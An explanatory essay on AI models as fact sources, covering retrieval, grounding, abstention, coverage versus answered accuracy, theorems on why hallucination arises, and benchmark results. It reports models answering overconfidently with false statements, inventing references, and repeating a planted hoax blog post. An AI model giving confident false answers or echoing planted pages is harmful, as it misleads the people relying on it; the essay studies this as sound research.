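# Can a machine be a reliable source of facts? Grounding, retrieval and the need for a trusted baseline

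## What a reliable machine fact source would have to do

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini answer factual questions in ordinary sentences, and many people now use them instead of an encyclopedia or a page of search results. In 2024 Google began placing AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, at the top of its search page. Most of these answers are right, but the wrong ones read just like the rest, so Google prints a warning under every answer: "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses." The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, quotes this warning.

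A reliable machine fact source would make statements that users could accept without a second check. People who want one often ask for an AI that states only verified facts, but that request does not define what counts as verifying a fact or how many questions the system would have to answer.

### Three meanings of "verified"

Bob Marley's home in Kingston, Jamaica, became a museum in 1986. Asked for the year, Google's AI Overview answered 1987, according to The Star. *Marley Museum Opens*, on the Daily Gleaner's front page for 12 May 1986, carried a photograph of Prime Minister Edward Seaga cutting the ribbon the day before, on the fifth anniversary of Marley's death.

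Suppose Google had promised to verify the answer before showing it. It might have meant that the answer is true, so the museum did open in the year given. It might have meant only that the cited page supports the answer. A rough test of support is to put "according to this page" in front of the claim and ask whether a careful reader of the page would agree. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) formally defined this relation and called it "attributable to identified sources". Or Google might have meant that the answer had passed a checker, a program (often another language model) that judges whether a claim is supported or true.

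An answer can easily be supported by a source and still be false. An assistant that dated the opening of the Bob Marley Museum to 1987 could cite the Jamaica Observer (2021), which reported that the museum "officially opened in 1987". It could also cite the museum's own website, according to which Marley lived in the house until 1981 and his widow converted it "six years later". Both citations would represent their sources accurately, and most rules of thumb for picking good sources would rank a national newspaper and the institution itself near the top. A Jamaica Gleaner (2015) page supports both 1986 and 1987. It dates the decision to convert the house to six years after Marley's death, which would be 1987, but the opening to 11 May 1986, about a year earlier.

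An answer can also be true when its citation doesn't support it. Google's Overview linked to a Facebook post by Marley's daughter Cedella, which had photographs of a visit but no opening date; a travel blog that was vague about the opening; and a Wikipedia article that at the time gave both 1986 and 1987. Had the Overview answered 1986 and cited the Facebook post, the answer would have been true but the citation worthless. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a link opens, whether the page is on topic, and whether it supports the particular claim. The Facebook post passes the first two tests and fails the third, which a reader who only glances at the link would not notice.

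True answers with weak citations are common. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that Oumi, the startup that analysed AI Overviews for the New York Times, found the correct answer in about 91% of them, but that only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. Oumi judged correctness only on the answer to the question asked, whereas full support required backing for every claim in the Overview, so an Overview with the right answer and one unsupported claim about something else would have failed the stricter test.

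A hoax from early 2026 shows how little support is worth when the page is bad. Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota and put himself first among tech journalists. A day later Google's answer ranked him first too. Gemini had copied the text almost word for word, according to Gizmodo, and OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) lists ChatGPT among the systems that repeated the story. Anyone comparing those answers with the cited page would have found them in good order. (Google's answer later dropped Germain.)

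A system can also find a page with the right information and still give a wrong answer. In response to a question about when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's Overview linked to the organisation's website, which lists him, but stated that there was no record of his induction.

A checker's verdict depends on what it compares the answer with. Developers usually score assistants against an answer key, a set of reference answers prepared in advance. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found "noisy and incorrect labels" in SimpleQA, a widely used set of factual questions from OpenAI, and built a cleaned set of 1,000 questions to replace it. If a key had 1987 for the Marley museum, even a perfect checker would pass the false answer and reject the true one. Checkers also make mistakes when comparing answers with the key.

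### What the parts of the system do

The core of an assistant is a language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to predict the next word. It writes an answer by making such predictions one after another. The training text has no labels marking statements as true or false (OpenAI, *Why language models hallucinate*, 2025). This is one of several reasons why language models hallucinate, that is, produce plausible false statements as if they were fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

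Retrieval means finding documents relevant to a question and giving them to the model before it answers. For the Marley question, a search might turn up the Observer article, the museum's website and, with luck, the old front page. The model could then answer from these instead of relying on what it retained from training. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) notes that retrieval introduces its own failures, in the search and in the selection of evidence. The search can miss the one document with the correct answer, or the model can draw on the wrong passage.

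Grounding means linking each statement in an answer to a document that is meant to support it. The link shows a reader where to check, but it doesn't guarantee that the document supports the statement. Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". A cautious assistant that found the Jamaican sources split between 1986 and 1987 might reasonably abstain, though a better one would work out which source to believe.

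To work that out, an assistant has to stop checking somewhere. The baseline is whatever a fact source accepts without further checking, such as a list of trusted publishers, a set of measurements, or a proof checker, which is a program that tests each step of a formal mathematical proof. Tests of AI systems have baselines too. In one part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of tests of factual accuracy, every reference answer must have explicit support in Wikipedia. This rule was chosen to test recall of facts that models had probably met in training, but it also means that Wikipedia determines which answers count as right. The rule would not have helped with the Marley question while the Wikipedia article gave both years.

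The case for 1986 also relies on a baseline, the front page of a newspaper, the Gleaner. Preferring it to the museum's own website requires judging that a photograph and caption printed the day after an event are better evidence of its date than a summary written years later. Retrieval can fetch both documents and grounding can link to them, but neither supplies that judgment. The Gleaner's reliability could also be questioned.

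### Coverage and answered accuracy

Two numbers describe how a fact source performs when it may abstain. Coverage is the share of the questions asked that it answers. Answered accuracy is the share of the answers given that are correct. If a system faces N questions, answers C of them correctly and E of them wrongly, then

coverage = (C + E) / N

answered accuracy = C / (C + E)

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses the same coverage formula and pairs it with the error rate among answers, E / (C + E), which is one minus answered accuracy.

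Imagine two systems that each face the same 1,000 questions.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 1,000 | 700 |
| Right answers | 900 | 693 |
| False answers | 100 | 7 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 300 |
| Coverage | 100% | 70% |
| Answered accuracy | 90% | 99% |

B makes 7 false statements and A makes 100, but A also gives 207 more right answers than B. Dividing those 207 extra right answers by A's 93 extra false ones gives about 2.2, so B is the better system if a false answer does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A is probably better for a pub quiz. Almost anyone would choose B for drug doses, though they might still consider 7 errors too many.

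The scoring rule in Terven and colleagues' experiments quantifies this trade-off with a threshold t between 0 and 1. A right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. With t at 0.9, B scores 693 × 0.1 − 7 × 0.9 = 63. A scores 900 × 0.1 − 100 × 0.9 = 0, the same as if it had abstained on every question.

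Any single score depends on an unstated choice of this kind. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that plain accuracy over all questions counts an abstention as a wrong answer, which would put A ahead of B by 90% to 69.3%. Accuracy on answered questions alone ignores abstentions, so it doesn't show how much they reduce coverage.

The phrase "hallucination rate" needs care. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, defines it as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including abstentions and partial answers. By this definition, system A has a hallucination rate of 100% even though it gets nine answers in ten right, because it never abstains when it fails. B's rate is 7 out of 307, or about 2%.

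Real models differ in the same way as A and B, although the gaps are less tidy. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its o4-mini got 24% of SimpleQA questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. Its newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model had slightly higher plain accuracy, but its answered accuracy was about 24%, compared with about 46% for the newer model. The newer model's coverage was about half as large.

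Models have improved a great deal since. In late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis ranking with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and abstained or answered only in part on the remaining 9% or so. It therefore gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it failed to get right, compared with only 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The testers deliberately made the test hard, removing questions that models found too easy, so these figures don't show how often the models make errors in everyday use.

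The demand that a system state only verified facts is trivial to meet unless the system must also have some minimum coverage. Kalai and colleagues observe that a program that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same research, Vempala raises this program as an objection to a simple statement of their theorem on why models hallucinate. The program has zero coverage, and its answered accuracy is undefined because it is 0 divided by 0. Kalai and colleagues also mention a model that makes no errors because it memorises an error-free body of text and repeats it. This model is more useful, but it covers only what somebody has already written down correctly.

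A machine fact source should therefore be judged by how many questions it can answer at a given error rate. Most systems can make fewer errors by answering only when they are more confident, but they then answer fewer questions. It is harder to make a system answer more questions with a lower error rate, and Terven and colleagues had mixed results when they tried. They took Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model working without retrieval, and trained a separate selector to decide which of its answers to show. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, the selector showed answers to 30.9% of questions, with an error rate of 14.5% among those answers. A filter based on the model's own confidence showed answers to 20.2%, with an error rate of 23.0%. The selector also beat the filter on another question set, NQ-Open, but under their scoring rule a system that never answered would have done better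 than either.

### Where opinions divide

People who regard reliability as an engineering problem expect better training, retrieval and abstention to keep raising coverage while errors become rare. Others argue that some error is unavoidable in principle for any system that answers a broad range of questions. A philosophical objection is that if every fact source rests on something it has not checked, "verified" can only mean verified against some baseline. Some who accept this want the baseline to be small and explicit enough for people to inspect, and others want a public procedure for challenging and correcting it.

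Much of the disagreement is about how often deployed assistants give correct answers and sound citations, and whether automated checkers can catch their errors. The rest concerns whether a machine can distinguish good sources from bad ones, and whether it can give any reliable answer to questions on which informed people disagree.

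## The view that reliability is an engineering problem

People who regard reliability as an engineering problem treat a false answer like a fault in any other machine. Some step in the process produced the error, and a developer who finds that step can improve it, add a check after it, or make the system abstain when it fails. If this works at every step, developers can make the error rate as low as they like, though the system will answer fewer questions and need more computing.

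In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular assistants what PGGB stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. PGGB is the Production Guild of Great Britain, a film and television trade body. Apparently none of the assistants had searched the web, where they would probably have found the answer.

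### From question to cited answer

Lewis and colleagues gave this remedy its name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), in which they connected a language model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia. Commercial assistants now search the whole web but follow much the same steps.

Before anyone asks a question, developers split each document into passages, often of a hundred to a few hundred words, because a short passage is easier to match to a question than a whole report. If a careless split puts the Guild's full name at the end of one passage and its initials at the start of the next, neither passage shows what the initials stand for. The developers then build an index. A keyword index lists the passages that contain each word, which suits rare strings like PGGB. Another common kind stores a list of numbers for each passage, computed so that passages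 with similar meanings get similar numbers. It can match "Who runs the organisation?" to a passage about a chief executive even if the two share no words.

When a question arrives, the system searches the index and retrieves perhaps a hundred passages. A slower program compares each passage with the question and ranks them. The system then gives the language model the best five or ten and instructs it to answer from them, citing a passage for each statement. A checker may compare the statements with the cited passages. The system shows the answer, or declines to answer if the passages were irrelevant or the check failed.

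### The error arithmetic

Suppose that a system finds the right page for 95% of questions, reports its content faithfully 96% of the time, and that 98% of the pages are true. If an answer is right only when all three steps succeed, the share of right answers is

0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 ≈ 0.894

or about 89%. Three steps that each look excellent therefore produce a system that is wrong about once in nine or ten questions. If the system abstains whenever it finds no page, the first factor affects coverage instead of accuracy, and answered accuracy rises to 0.96 × 0.98, or about 94%.

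| Per 1,000 questions | Always answers | Abstains when it finds no page |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 894 | 894 |
| False answers | 106 | 56 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 50 |
| Coverage | 100% | 95% |
| Answered accuracy | 89% | 94% |

An engineer could next work on the 56 remaining errors, of which 38 come from misreported pages and 18 from pages that are themselves false. A checker that caught 30 of the 38 without rejecting any correct answers would raise accuracy on answered questions to about 97%, at 92% coverage. It would not catch the 18, because those answers match their sources. To catch those, the engineer might require a second page that agrees with the first. If two pages are each false 2% of the time and their errors are independent, both are false only 0.04% of the time.

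These multiplications assume that failures are independent, meaning that a failure at one step is no more likely on questions where another step fails. The assumption hardly affects the first calculation. If the three kinds of failure never fell on the same question, 89% of answers would be right, and if they overlapped as much as possible, 95% would be. It matters much more for the two pages, because when one has copied the other, both are false 2% of the time, fifty times the rate for independent pages. The Jamaica Observer and the Bob Marley Museum's website both pointed to 1987, so a rule that two sources must agree would have accepted the wrong year.

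The second column of the table also depends on the system detecting when it has no page that answers the question. A search nearly always returns something, perhaps a page about another organisation with the same initials. If the model doesn't detect that the page is irrelevant, it will probably write a plausible answer anyway.

### Why a trained model guesses

Kalai and colleagues explain this tendency by comparing the task of writing a valid statement with that of judging whether a given statement is valid. They show that writing is, in a precise sense, at least as hard as judging, so a model that would judge badly must also write falsehoods.

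For the judging task, they imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training text, which they assume contains no errors, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement it might write. If there are |E| plausible errors, the model's verdict counts as "valid" whenever the probability it assigns is above 1/|E|. The theorem is then

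error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where the error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

The proof handles two kinds of misjudgment. In the first, the model assigns a falsehood a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|. Each falsehood makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model writes it at least twice as often as the test presents it. In the second, the model assigns a valid statement a probability at or below the threshold. A calibrated model puts as much of its total probability below the threshold as real text does. Valid statements there can account for at most |V|/|E| of the total, so the rest of the probability below the threshold must go to errors. Pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, tends to keep the calibration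 error δ small, because a model with too much or too little probability above the threshold could improve its predictions by simply rescaling its probabilities.

Birthdays show why the result matters. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the |V|/|E| term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. A person's name doesn't reveal the date, so nobody could pass the judging test for a birthday missing from the training text.

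Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample leaves out. If 20% of the butterflies in a collector's net belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is also about 20%. In the same way, the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives an estimate of how many similar facts it lacks. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

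The exact bound is a little weaker. For N training examples it subtracts the 2/364, the calibration term δ, and a further (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. With perfect calibration, the 20% falls to about 18% for 100 million examples and about 8% for one million. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats a birthday missing from the training text as if it were drawn at random after training, which is valid because training cannot depend on it. The supplement also describes a program that nearly attains the bound. It memorises every birthday in its training text and, for the others, either abstains as often as the text does or picks a date at random.

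Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), which did not consider prompts or the option of abstaining. The newer theorem's bound holds even when the training text contains many "I don't know" replies. Adding such replies is therefore not enough, because a model that imitates the text will abstain about as often as the text does and guess the rest of the time.

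Later training can break the imitation. A model that says "I don't know" whenever it lacks the fact abstains far more often than its training text, so δ is large and the bound no longer forces any errors. The extreme case is the program that always abstains, which is terribly calibrated in this sense. Retrieval offers another way out, since a missing birthday may be on a web page. In OpenAI's summary of the research, Kalai and colleagues accordingly reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, though they accept that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. (Arguments from computability theory aim at a stronger conclusion.)

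Some errors have nothing to do with rare facts. A trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from only the previous two. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only the words "out of", so it cannot choose properly between "her mind" and "his mind". Kalai and colleagues prove that its error rate on this pair of sentences is at least one half. Modern models use far more context and avoid this error. They still invent references to books and articles, even though people mention publications often enough that few should be one-off facts. A database of titles would do better, which is a good reason to look references up instead of relying on the model's memory.

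### When an answer is worth the risk

A system that may abstain needs a rule for when to do so. Let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, where L is the penalty for an error. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With no penalty the threshold is zero, so a guess never hurts. With L = 1 the system should answer when it is more than 50% confident, with L = 3 when it is more than 75% confident, and with L = 9 when it is more than 90% confident. At L = 9, an answer given with 80% confidence has an expected score of 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1. Ten such answers would earn 8 points and lose 18. (The threshold t in Terven and colleagues' scoring rule is the same quantity, L/(1 + L).)

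This rule is the engineers' best argument that errors can be made as rare as anyone wants. If a system's stated confidence is accurate, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, then no answer it shows has more than a 1/(1 + L) chance of being wrong. With L set to 99, at most about 1% of its answers will be false, and with L set to 999, at most about 0.1%. The system can reach the lower rate without any added knowledge by declining to answer more often.

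The argument depends entirely on the stated confidence being accurate.

### What models do when told the penalty

Kalai and colleagues tested whether current models can follow such a rule. They put the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, first without mentioning how they would score the answers. They then added a simple safeguard. Each model answered every question twice, the same model judged whether the two answers agreed, and if they did not, the system replied "I don't know". The published scores, with no penalty and with a penalty of 1, give approximately these results:

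| Without → with the safeguard | Right | Wrong | Answered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 72% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 53% → 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 51% → 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 55% → 63% |

Asking twice removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the four models, a large reduction for such a crude method. It also withheld some of every model's right answers, so a developer who looked only at right answers would reject it.

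The researchers then used what they call an open rubric, stating the scoring rule in each question, for example that abstaining would earn 75% of the credit for a right answer. With this rubric, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. It helped slightly even with no penalty, because in that case the judge picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. Models also abstained more as the penalty rose, with one exception.

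The four models without the safeguard abstained far too rarely. At penalties of L = 3 and L = 9, they all had negative scores, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them. A negative score at L = 9 means more than 10% of the answers given were wrong, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence. At L = 3, more than a quarter were wrong. The models were strongly overconfident, and raising L in the instructions didn't produce the error rate the formula predicts.

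A smaller comparison in the same paper is more encouraging. When the models were told nothing about scoring, o4-mini got more questions right than the newer, more cautious GPT-5-mini, much as in OpenAI's 2025 figures. When both were told to give their best guess every time, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had looked less accurate only because it guessed less often.

### Teaching models to abstain

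The easiest approach is to write a better prompt. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked models to report their confidence, told them how answers would be scored, and added a few principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. A right answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0.4, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only above 70% confidence. The study used PopQA, a set of questions that leans towards obscure facts, and made the model guess after each abstention to see what answer it had withheld.

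Without special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of its answers wrong. With the full prompt, it answered 56% and got 36% of those answers wrong. It abstained selectively, declining 64% of the questions it would have got wrong while still answering 81% of those it would have got right. But a model that answered only when it was more than 70% confident, and judged its confidence accurately, would have got less than 30% of its answers wrong. Ranking GPT-5 mini's answers by stated confidence and showing the top 56% worked slightly better than the full prompt, with 32% wrong. Across three models, however, the full prompt did better, by 28.7% on the researchers' measure of how well abstentions target errors.

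Simply allowing a model to say "I don't know" has inconsistent effects. Under that instruction, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and got 22% of its answers wrong, while the small Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2% of the questions.

Training can change a model's behavior more deeply than prompting. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a model with 4 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, that learned from rewards to estimate its chance of being right and to abstain below a threshold set by the user. On a hard mathematics test, abstaining improved the model's ratio of right answers to hallucinations by 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. The researchers trained the model on mathematics, but the ability carried over to factual questions in other fields, which suggests that a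 model can learn caution as a general skill.

It makes sense that a small model can recognize when it can't answer a question. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A model that has learned no Māori can say so, but one that has learned a little must work out whether it has learned enough to answer.

### The newest models without retrieval

The most useful record of progress is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test that had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software. The models cannot search and are told to answer only if confident. At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had more right answers than wrong ones, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth.

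Later rankings from Artificial Analysis and a report on Gemini 3 Pro in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* cover the next year. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores, and answered accuracy excludes partly correct answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Answered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 54% |
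| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 40% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 87% |

The last row comes from the harder, revised test. Most models scored lower on it than on the original, according to Artificial Analysis, so the table probably understates the latest gain. Within about a year, the best models began answering far more questions correctly while making far fewer errors. The engineering view predicts this improvement on both measures, which is harder to achieve than improvement on only one.

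Google's models changed most in how they handle questions they can't answer. Gemini 3 Flash had a hallucination rate of 91%, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*. Gemini 4 Argon's rate is 4%, so it gave at most about 4 wrong answers per 100 questions, but it also answered fewer questions as a result. Its net score is no higher than the third-placed entry's 64, so it got at most about two-thirds of the questions right, compared with 79% for Fable 5.2.

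A low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence that a model is reliable. In an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a very small model that presumably abstained on most questions.

The choice of penalty also matters at the top of the ranking. The net score uses L = 1, so it favours answering at 51% confidence. With L = 9, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, worse than a model that never answered. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since nobody told Fable that an error would lose nine points, and it might have abstained more if they had. But a hospital pharmacist who consulted it without search would want the stricter rule, and the four models in the SimpleQA experiment didn't follow that rule even when told about it.

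### Who pays for an abstention

Critics of this programme can accept that abstention works and still doubt that companies will sell models that abstain. Developers choose models partly by their scores on well-known tests. Kalai and colleagues examined ten of these tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave a little, but under its scoring instructions an honest "I don't know" could still get 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could get 5 or 6.

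Users may push the same way. Someone who gets "I don't know" from one assistant can ask another, and may well never find out if the second gives a confident but false answer. An assistant that answered only 56% of questions would look broken to most people, even if its answers were much more reliable than a rival's.

Newer models aren't always more cautious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is about the same. Whether that counts as progress depends on how serious an error would be for the person asking.

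Engineers propose to change the scoring. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to state a penalty for wrong answers in each question, so that a model has to guess when the penalty is low and abstain when it is high. Some of this has already happened, since Anthropic and Artificial Analysis now report net scores. But Kalai and colleagues point out that users rarely specify a confidence threshold. An assistant would therefore have to infer from the question alone that a wrong expansion of the abbreviation PGGB is a nuisance and a wrong weight limit for a lift could kill someone.

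## The view that error cannot be removed in principle

Better training and more abstention can lower a language model's error rate, but several researchers say they have proved that it can't reach zero for any model, however large or well trained. Most of their proofs use computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a program can solve at all. The core mathematics is old and sound, but its implications for a system that answers ordinary questions are much less clear.

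### A truth built to defeat every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a model as a program that answers questions, and the truth as a function that gives each question its one correct answer. They count a model as hallucinating if it gets at least one question wrong. Their proof uses diagonalisation, a technique Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

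Suppose every answer is a whole number. We can put the models in one numbered list and the questions in another, and write each model's answers in a row.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 2 | **6** |
| Truth | 5 | 3 | 7 |

The bottom row is each bold number on the diagonal plus 1. This makes model 1 wrong on question 1, model 2 wrong on question 2 and model 3 wrong on question 3, even though model 3 happens to be right on question 1. The same rule applies to every model on the list, however long it is, so each one gets at least one question wrong. More training doesn't change this, because Xu and colleagues give each stage of a model's training its own row.

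One error per model would hardly matter, so a stronger version of the construction makes the true answer to question n differ from the answers of all the first n models. If the first three models answer question 3 with 1, 9 and 6, the true answer can be any other number. Model 1 is then wrong on every question, and model 1,000 can be right only on the first 999.

The list can't contain every model that always gives an answer. If a program could list them all, another program could compute the bottom row, and that program would have to be on the list and contradict itself. Xu and colleagues therefore need a list that a program could generate, such as all models whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, which they say includes all existing models. For models in general, they prove that each gets some truth wrong, but the truth can differ from model to model.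 Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, later found a single truth that every model gets wrong, but no program can compute it.

The truth in the table depends on what the models answer, whereas the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1986 regardless of what any model outputs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which restates the argument, notes that it presumes a truth that can be defined outside the set of models. Diagonalisation therefore proves that no model is right in every conceivable world, but it does not prove that some model must be wrong about the museum in this one. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) illustrates the argument with a request for a grammatical sentence that the model is incapable of generating, which no model can fulfil but few people need from a source of facts.

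Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one, and they list real problems that whole classes of models cannot solve. One is to write out every string of n letters using only two letters. For n = 50 there are more than a quadrillion strings, so no practical model could finish. Another is to decide whether one statement in first-order logic, a standard formal language, follows from another, which no program can do in every case. These problems are real, but a sensible assistant would answer the first request by explaining that the list is too long. That reply would mislead nobody, yet it counts as a hallucination under Xu and colleagues' definition.

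They also exempt systems that use outside knowledge, such as a database or search engine, because these get information about the truth from something other than training examples. But if developers freeze the database, the model and database together are just a larger program, and the diagonal argument applies again. The argument fails only when the outside source can keep supplying facts about how the world turns out.

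### Infinitely many errors that almost nobody meets

Suzuki and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it matters in practice. Suppose that people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers the first 20 questions correctly and all the rest incorrectly makes infinitely many errors, but its users see an error only about once in a million questions.

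Suzuki and colleagues prove that a suitable training method can make the probability of error as small as anyone likes, whatever the truth is. Their proof needs several conditions:

- Every question has an acceptable answer, and the training data contains only acceptable answers. An acceptable answer may be that the usual axioms of mathematics don't settle the question.
- The training questions are independent samples from the same distribution as the questions that users will ask.
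- There is enough training data. To say in advance how much is enough, one also needs a limit on how often very long questions occur.

The method in the proof memorises each training question with its answer and returns a blank for any other question. With enough examples, nearly every question anyone asks has already appeared in training.

"Enough" is enormous, though. If the alphabet has k symbols and a share r of questions is longer than n characters, the proof asks for about

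(kⁿ⁺¹ / r) × ln(kⁿ⁺¹ / 2r)

examples. Take 27 symbols, a limit of 20 characters and an r of just under 0.5%, which is what a 1% error rate with 99% confidence requires. The formula then gives about 10³⁴ examples, for questions barely long enough to ask when Marley died. Suzuki and colleagues show that no cleverer method could do much better in the worst case without exploiting regularities in language. Real models do exploit them, and the researchers don't suggest that anyone needs 10³⁴ examples in practice. They want to show that if a model's errors are a practical problem, the fault lies in its data or its algorithm and not in diagonalisation.

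They succeed in that, but their conditions also show why the problem is hard. Training data contains false answers. The result would survive some of these as long as the most frequent answer to each question was acceptable, but for the Marley museum the most frequent answer may well be 1987. The proof also holds the truth fixed, so it gives no guarantee about this morning's election result. (The statistical bound of Kalai and colleagues concerns facts that the training text lacks, so the two results don't conflict.)

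### How much a system that is never wrong can answer

A model can avoid errors by abstaining, but Xu and colleagues respond that however often it abstains, once it answers a question it hasn't seen, there is some possible world in which that answer is wrong. This is true of any answer by anyone, and we learn little from it about systems that abstain well.

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, asks the better question of how much a system can answer if it is never wrong. The system may reply Yes, No or Abstain. It is sound if every Yes and No is correct. It covers a set of questions if it replies Yes or No to all of them, not just to a large share.

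Imamura's example is a formal theory of arithmetic, meaning a fixed set of axioms about adding and multiplying whole numbers. Some sentences, such as 2 + 2 = 4, are provable from the axioms. Others, such as 2 + 2 = 5, are refutable, meaning that their negations are provable. If the axioms are consistent, no sentence is both, and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some sentences are neither. The task is to write a program that replies Yes to every provable sentence and No to every refutable one. The program must also reply to the remaining sentences, but any reply is allowed.

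No program can meet this request, although it looks modest. The standard proof begins by assuming that a program P can meet it. Logicians can then construct a sentence G that amounts to "P does not reply Yes to G".

If P replies Yes to G, we can prove this from the axioms, because checking a finite run of a program takes only elementary arithmetic. G is then refutable, so P should have replied No. If P replies No or abstains, we can prove that too. G is then provable, so P should have replied Yes.

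Mathematicians call the provable and refutable sentences computably inseparable, which means that no program can compute a set containing all of the provable ones and none of the refutable ones. The sentences to which P replies Yes would form such a set, so no program can do what P is supposed to do. The argument does not depend on how P works, so it applies equally to a neural network, a search engine and any combination of them.

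A sound program is still easy to build. It can search for a proof or refutation for an hour, confirm whatever it finds with a proof checker, and abstain if it finds nothing. It never misreports what the axioms prove, but it abstains on every sentence whose proof or refutation takes more than an hour to find. A program with no time limit would eventually find every proof and refutation, but it would run forever on a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute, and its user would never know whether to keep waiting. Imamura shows that for harder pairs of sets, even allowing the program to run forever isn't enough.

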